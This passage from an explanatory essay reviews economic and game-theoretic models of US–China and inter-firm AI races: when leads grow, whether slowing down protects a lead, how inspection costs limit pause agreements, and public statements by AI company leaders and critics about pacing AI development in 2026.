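Let *p*, *q* and *r* be the yearly rates at which the gaps in quality, deployment and hardware close by themselves. *β* measures how much deployment improves quality, *ρ* how much quality increases deployment, and *μ* how much extra income adds to hardware. Suppose also that investors respond quickly to differences in productivity. With plenty of hardware, the blocs diverge if

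*βρ* > *pq*.

When hardware is scarce, they diverge if

*βμ* > *p*(*r* − *μ*).

The leader and follower also diverge, in either case, if *p* is negative, meaning that better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster than the follower can copy it. Sytsma calls this an intelligence explosion. The first condition is what the report calls a development flywheel, and the second describes a leader that protects its position by reinvesting in hardware. Slower investment delays but does not prevent divergence in the first case, and it makes the condition more complicated in the second.

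In one of the report's illustrative cases, *p*, *q* and *r* are all 0.15, *β* is 0.2, *ρ* is 0.4 and *μ* is 0.05. With plenty of hardware, the gap would grow, since 0.08 is more than 0.0225. With scarce hardware, it would shrink, since 0.01 is less than 0.015, but so slowly that the follower would hardly notice. The gap would take about 32 years to halve.

Chip controls could make the gap grow. If they cut *r* from 0.15 to 0.10, the right-hand side falls to 0.0075, though the gap would still take almost 60 years to double. This calculation applies Sytsma's equations to a policy that the report doesn't test. The report instead tests measures that the follower takes against the leader, such as restricting the leader's supply chains once the leader's income is five times the follower's. A medium-strength version of this policy prevents a 100-fold income gap in 68 percent of the cases without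 an intelligence explosion, but in only 6 percent of those with one.

Sytsma also simulated a 20-year period under 4,000 combinations of assumptions. The blocs converged in about 21 percent of the runs, while the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's in just over half. Of the runs with a 100-fold gap, 96 percent involved an intelligence explosion. A longer head start made the eventual gap larger but hardly changed how often the blocs converged.

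These percentages aren't probabilities, because they depend on the range chosen for *p*. Sytsma drew *p* evenly from −0.5 to 0.3, so about five-eighths of the runs had an intelligence explosion by assumption, and all of those diverged. Of the other runs, more than half converged and only about one in 20 reached a 100-fold gap.

The range for *p* may also be too low for AI, because it comes largely from studies of how fast ordinary research loses its value. If China is 5.2 points behind and gains 14 points a year, even the highest value, 0.3, implies that copying supplies only about 11 percent of its progress. If China copies more than that, the quality gap closes faster than in any of Sytsma's runs. According to the report, if catching up becomes easier as the gap widens, fewer cases diverge, and in those that do, the gap may become very large but eventually stop growing.

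A ceiling would change the result more fundamentally. In the report's "scaling wall" case, the blocs return to parity because Sytsma assumes that leads fade quickly and that the leader learns little from deployment. The equations have no ceiling. If both blocs reached one, the quality gap would be zero, deployment could no longer improve the models, and the leader could reinvest its income only in hardware. For nearly all the values in the report, the hardware gap closes faster than this reinvestment widens it. In the case above, it would shrink by 10 percent a year and halve in about seven years. The leader could therefore stay richer and run far more AI for years after its models had stopped being better.

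### What to watch for

If AI stops improving, the lack of progress alone won't show whether it has reached a ceiling or another temporary plateau like the one in 2023. The evidence for a ceiling would be stronger if scores on many difficult tests stopped rising together while developers kept adding computing power. If progress stalled only where chips or electricity were short, the shortage would probably be the cause, and the leader might keep its advantage.

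During a stall, the gap in points is a better guide than the lag in months. A follower that relies on its own research should close the gap at a steady pace, while one that mostly copies should start fast and then slow down. Private tests are a better measure of the gap, because a follower can match the leader on public tests without being as capable. If the leader stops selling access to its best model and the follower's progress then slows, distillation was probably important to that progress.

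Economic evidence for Sytsma's kind of divergence would have to show that the leader's hardware and deployment are growing faster than the follower's, and that its extra users are making its models better. If Chinese models keep matching American ones within months despite having far fewer users, deployment is probably not improving American models enough to keep China behind.

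## Would slowing down protect a lead in AI?

Slowing down while a rival keeps going probably wouldn't protect a lead in AI. In the economic models of AI competition published in 2026, a leader that does this gives up part of its lead. An agreement that slows both sides can preserve the lead, but only while each side has time to catch the other cheating. The leaders in these models accept slower progress because AI is dangerous, and most of them would race if it were harmless.

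### Slowing down while the rival races

Gan's scale of AI capability runs from 0, where AI can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. A leader at full speed goes from 0 to 1 in 18 months. Better AI speeds up research, so the second half takes about three of those months.

The follower's progress per month is

0.0016 × 2^(*t*/12) × 10^*f* + 0.106 × *G*,

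where *t* is the number of months since the start, *f* is the follower's level and *G* is the gap. The first term is the follower's own research. It doubles every year as computing power grows, and it is ten times as fast at the top of the scale as at the bottom. The second term is diffusion, which closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month.

The leader starts at 0 and the follower at −0.058. With these numbers the follower is six months behind, as before. It gets 81 percent of its initial progress from diffusion and needs 12 months to catch up with a halted leader. A follower that had as much computing power as the leader and didn't copy at all would need only 4.4 months.

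The leader can also slow down without stopping. At full speed, it spends half its computing power on capability research and 5 percent on safety. The table shows what happens if it spends a smaller share on capability research and 25 percent on safety while the follower keeps racing.

| Leader's computing power spent on capability research | Months until the leader reaches the top | Follower's shortest catch-up time along the way, in months | Chance of catastrophe |
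|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent (full speed) | 18 | 9.9 | 80 percent |
| 5 percent | 33 | 4.5 | 41 percent |
| 0.85 percent | 47 | 0 | 67 percent |

(The 33 months is calculated from Gan's equations. The other numbers are his.) Cutting research to 5 percent delays the leader by 15 months and halves the risk, but it uses up most of the leader's safety margin. If anything goes wrong, the leader may have only four and a half months before the follower catches up. At 0.85 percent, the follower catches up just as the leader reaches the top. The risk is higher again because the follower, which Gan assumes to be less careful, spends much longer developing powerful AI and accounts for 64 of the 67 percentage points.

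The timing of a slowdown also matters. Gan considers a rule that slows a country's development whenever the monthly danger reaches a fixed limit. With no rival, the rule cuts the leader's chance of catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent. With a racing follower, it raises the total chance of catastrophe from 80 to 97 percent, because the leader slows down late, when AI is already powerful, and the follower can catch up. A leader that instead halts development for the first 12 months and works only on safety cuts the total to 29 percent, but uses up its whole lead.

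### If the top of the scale were a ceiling

These risks assume that the first country to reach the top ends the danger for both. If the follower instead continues to the top, the chance of catastrophe after the leader's 12-month halt is 94 percent.

Suppose instead that AI is harmless and can't improve beyond 1, the top of the scale. If both countries race, the leader reaches this ceiling in month 18, when the follower is at about 0.36. The follower catches up about ten months later.

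If the leader needs a gap of only 0.05 to be superior, slightly less than its starting gap, racing keeps it superior for about 27 months, while holding the gap at 0.05 keeps it superior for about 42. Both figures follow from Gan's equations but aren't in his paper. The earlier argument for a steady pace therefore also works with his numbers for AI, because the follower copies so much.

The racing leader's gap, however, reaches about 0.65, 13 times the steady leader's. The steady pace is better only if the extra lead is worth very little. It also requires the leader to know where the ceiling is, which the leader couldn't tell from its own progress because AI in Gan's model improves faster and faster until it reaches the ceiling. If research instead became harder near the ceiling, the leader would get some warning, and the follower's last steps would take longer under either policy.

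### Pausing together

The AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about AI, proposes a mutual slowdown called Plan A. The group also supplied Gan's figures for the lag and the catch-up time. According to Gan, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They would pause frontier development in 2035, when AI had reached the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040. Each side would declare its computing power, and inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. Companies could train models only in audited facilities and would have to make their research transparent.

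Gan asks how long two countries would keep such an agreement if each could secretly break it. In his example, survival is worth 1 to each country and full control of AI is worth another 4. If both pause or both develop AI, they share control equally. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one develops AI and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

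| What happens | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| A country advances secretly and its rival doesn't respond in time | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both countries race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| A country keeps pausing while its rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Both countries prefer a mutual pause to a race, by 1.5 each, but each would do even better by cheating. If inspectors discover the cheating in time, the other country restarts its own programme and the cheat gets only 1.0. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if the chance of timely discovery is at least

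(3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0) ≈ 32 percent.

Neither country will spend more on inspections than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement. At Gan's assumed prices, that amount buys enough monitoring to uncover a secret programme after 18 months on average. Inspectors have as long as the follower needs to catch up, and that time shrinks during the pause as computing power grows.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time, in months | Best affordable chance of discovering a secret programme in time |
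|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 49 percent |
| 12 | 8.6 | 38 percent |
| 18 | 7.1 | 33 percent |
| 24 | 5.7 | 27 percent |

The chance falls to the required minimum of 32 percent in month 18.9. After that, the agreement isn't worth the monitoring needed to prevent cheating, even though the visible gap between the countries hasn't changed.

How long the agreement can last depends heavily on the assumptions. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last through month 31.8, beyond which Gan's example no longer applies. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement can't start. The limit falls to month 10.9 if a country needs two months to restart its programme after a discovery, or if computing power doubles every three months instead of six. An agreement that also stopped the growth of computing power would keep the catch-up time from shrinking.

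An agreement lasts longer if it also requires both countries to do the same safety research. In Gan's example, this extends the limit to month 25.5, because a safer pause is worth more to both sides. Plan A's five-year pause would start when AI was much more capable than at the start of Gan's example, so 18.9 months isn't a forecast of when Plan A's pause would fail. But that pause would probably need very cheap monitoring or a limit on computing power.

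### Does a pause work better when the leader is further ahead?

A large lead helps because the follower needs longer to close it. If the two countries are equal when they pause, a country that cheats with a secret programme moves ahead immediately. Gan therefore asks how large a secret lead must be to decide the contest. If six months of full-speed progress is enough, an agreement between equals can't start. If it takes 12 months, the agreement can last until month 12.4.

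But an agreement is harder to sustain if the leader also expects to control more of the outcome. If the leader would get 55 percent of control instead of 50, the limit falls from month 18.9 to month 10.8. At 60 percent, it falls to month 2.9. The follower gains less from a pause that leaves it with a smaller share, so it is more tempted to cheat and less willing to pay for inspectors. A leader that wants an agreement to preserve its advantage may therefore have to give up some of it.

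In Gan's example, the pause holds mainly because AI is dangerous. If AI were harmless, each country would gain only 0.6 from the pause, through saved development costs, while successful cheating would yield 4.2 instead of 3.2. The chance of discovery would then have to be 70 percent to prevent cheating, but the monitoring that the countries were willing to pay for would provide only 23 percent, even at the start of the pause. (This calculation isn't in Gan's paper.) A pause meant only to keep the gap fixed would fail unless monitoring cost less than about a quarter of what it does in the example.

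An agreement to pause can also fail because racing is too dangerous. With the 80 percent chance of catastrophe from Gan's scenario, a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather keep pausing than restart the race. The follower would know this, so the threat to restart wouldn't deter it. After about six months of safety research, a race would be safe enough to make the threat credible, and the agreement could hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

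In Gan's example, a country that discovers cheating can restart research and recover its position. A ceiling would weaken this threat, because a leader that paused there would have nothing left to invent. It would need another way to punish a follower that cheated, such as trade sanctions. The follower would also gain less from cheating, since it could catch up but never overtake.

If AI has a finish line, cheating may matter less than the example suggests. A follower that cheats from the start of a 36-month pause overtakes the frozen leader after 12 months. After that, the follower has no one to copy, and its own research is only about 13 percent as fast as the leader's at the same capability. The leader therefore still reaches the finish line first, in month 39.6, even if it waits until the pause ends. Gan's limits on the length of an agreement therefore apply only if a temporary lead is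 valuable in itself.

### Waiting for safety research

Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that can slow down without any agreement, because both want to avoid the disaster that becomes possible once the more advanced firm passes the safety threshold.

In the earlier example, the threshold rises at half the firms' top speed. If two firms at the threshold both keep pace with it instead of racing, each gives up profit growth of 1 percent per unit of time. If one firm slows down while its rival races, it gives up 2.5 percent, half of the 5 percent that its own progress at top speed would add to its profit per unit of time. These two losses are the boundaries between three levels of risk.

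| Risk of disaster per unit of time beyond the threshold | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 1 percent | Both firms race, and lasting restraint is impossible |
| Between 1 and 2.5 percent | Both may race or both may keep pace with safety |
| Above 2.5 percent | The firms can keep pace with safety, and racing whatever happens is no longer an equilibrium |

The table assumes that the risk is the same however far the firms go beyond the threshold. If the risk rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh use an equivalent constant risk. In the middle range, each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Faster safety research makes restraint easier because the firms give up less growth while they wait for it.

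As described earlier, a firm that is ahead may go a little beyond the threshold before it pauses. The follower keeps racing during the pause, which lasts until either safety research or the follower catches up. If safety research is too far behind, the leader never pauses, because it would lose too much by waiting.

The safety threshold acts like a moving ceiling for the leader, where the follower can catch up. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader starts exactly at the threshold, 0.1 ahead of the follower, and the follower can move twice as fast as the threshold. If the leader stays at the threshold as it rises, the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time. The leader's total payoff, as a multiple of its initial profit, depends on what happens after that.

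| Leader's choice | Follower's behaviour after drawing level | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Keep pace with safety | Keeps pace too | 0.370 |
| Race from the start | Never draws level | 0.345 |
| Keep pace with safety, then race | Races | 0.340 |

The leader gives up its entire lead to avoid a disaster, which is worthwhile only if the follower then slows down as well. The leader can't keep its lead by approaching the threshold slowly, because the follower doesn't rely on copying and can race whatever the leader does. Unlike a leader at a technological ceiling, this leader could pull away at any time by accepting more risk.

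Restraint is harder to sustain when firms hide new capabilities until they deploy them, and the longest delay at which firms can still sustain it depends on the risk. Suppose the risk in the earlier example is 1.5 percent and the firms discount future profits at 10 percent per unit of time. Fudenberg and Koh's formula then implies that they can sustain restraint if the delay is no longer than about 4.4 units. At a risk of 1 percent, even the shortest delay makes restraint unsustainable, while above 2.5 percent the firms can sustain it however long the delay is.

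Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside AI companies could shorten the delay. A company might accept them even if they revealed its progress to rivals, because the rivals would then be more willing to slow down.

### Slow detection and distrust

*Racing to Ruin*, their earlier paper, assumes that firms that stop can't start again and that the danger comes only from developing new technology. Two firms that stop can therefore keep using what they have built without further risk. If each sees immediately when the other stops, they go at least as far as a firm whose rival had never started, but no further than a firm would go if it believed its rival was just about to stop. In one numerical example, these limits are 1.9 and 3.5 units of technology. Competition can therefore carry the firms well past the point where one firm alone would have stopped.

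The upper limit can disappear if firms are slow to notice that a rival has stopped. A firm that stops first loses profit while its rival keeps advancing, and it remains exposed to disaster until the rival notices and stops too. In another example, if firms take more than 15 units of time on average to notice, both may race forever, in which case disaster is certain. If they notice fast enough, they overshoot the limit only slightly, each hoping that the other will stop first.

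Distrust has a similar effect. Suppose each firm thinks its rival may never stop, and takes two units of time on average to notice if it does. With the same numbers for profit and danger, the firms always race to disaster if each thinks there is less than about a 9 percent chance that the other is willing to stop. Between 9 and 17 percent, they may stop together or race. Above 17 percent, a firm does better to stop first and hope that its rival follows. These thresholds are low only because racing is so dangerous in this example.

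Faster monitoring can make firms less likely to stop unless it is fast enough. A firm that can quickly confirm that its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for that confirmation before stopping itself, and if both firms wait, neither stops. At a trust level of about 8 percent, the firms can agree to stop together if detection takes more than 2.3 units of time, but not if it is somewhat faster. A firm is willing to stop first only when detection takes less than about 0.6 units. Evaluators who report a little faster may therefore do less good than Fudenberg and Koh's later model suggests.

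### What AI companies say about their lead

In January 2026, an interviewer at Davos asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he replied, according to *Racing to Ruin*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would also prefer that, but thought it would be very hard to enforce.

By June, Anthropic was publicly asking for the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". In *When AI builds itself*, it warned that AI might be able to design its own successors sooner than most institutions were prepared for. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported that the company had proposed a global coordination mechanism and pointed to arms-control agreements, but had given few specifics.

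Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further that September: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he thought even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would permanently give outside evaluators much the same access as employees so they could check its training and safety practices. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination would need government support because it might otherwise be illegal. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with the rest of the world.

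He didn't want China to overtake the United States and its allies in the meantime. He supported restrictions on selling China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation. He wanted to slow both the follower's own research and the diffusion of technology to it, so that the leader could slow down too without being overtaken. He presented the lead as a way to gain time for safety, not as the purpose of slowing down.

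By a rough estimate from Gan's calibration, a leader that slows down alone can gain 15 extra months and keep some of its lead, or 29 months if it is willing to reach the ceiling with no lead left. An extra year might therefore be possible without China's cooperation, but two years would use up nearly all of the lead.

OpenAI also promised to admit independent evaluators. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for AI legislation and described steps Anthropic had voluntarily taken toward them. Amodei argued that the size of the risk depended on how companies built AI and how societies governed it.

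### What governments and critics say

President Trump refused to slow down, saying that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI wins" (Chen, *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI*). He may have meant that the first country to develop advanced AI will win for good. If that is true, it would be a good reason to hurry.

The Global Times, a Chinese state-backed newspaper, called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook". It said he wanted to hold back China's AI with technological barriers and exclude China from governing the technology. It also argued that excluding China would make a loss of control more likely. The editorial may not have reflected the Chinese government's full position. In mid-September, the two governments were planning to discuss the risks of advanced AI, according to Chen.

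The editorial's complaint resembles the problem with unequal shares in Gan's example. China has less reason to join a slowdown that leaves it permanently behind, and export controls reduce what it would gain by joining. The controls could still help, because a weaker follower would have to cheat for longer before it caught up. A leader that wants an agreement might offer to relax some controls in return for inspections, but it would then have less time to respond if China cheated.

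Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Trump, but Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thought the West could slow down without losing its lead because China was too far behind. The measured lag of four to eight months doesn't support that much confidence, because a leader that stopped for long could lose a lead of that size.

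In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agreed that the United States couldn't simply stop while China continued. But he asked which AI capabilities a leader would be ahead in, by how much and for how long. He doubted that a slightly better model would give a country military dominance, since manufacturing, energy, alliances and skilled engineers also matter. If he is right, a small lead in models is worth less than either Amodei or Trump assumes, and a country would lose less by giving up part of that lead for safety.

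Other critics suspected that Anthropic was protecting its business. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition made AI more dangerous. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. A blog post, *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), had similarly argued in June that if everyone paused, a company with billions of dollars in revenue would keep earning it while its competitors made no progress.

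Whether slower progress would protect the leading company depends on the rules. If a company has to slow down only when it passes a safety threshold, its followers can keep advancing until they reach it too, as they do in Fudenberg and Koh's model, and the leader loses its advantage. If every company has to advance at the same limited rate, the leader stays ahead except where rivals can copy its work. Expensive safety requirements could even widen its lead, because a large company can spread the cost over more customers.

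The limits on unchecked progress in Amodei's second step might apply only to the most advanced companies, or they might also hold back smaller rivals. It would be hard to explain limits on only the most advanced companies as an attempt to protect Anthropic's lead. But if the limits also held back smaller rivals, they could both make AI safer and protect Anthropic, so their effect on competition wouldn't show why the company had asked for them.
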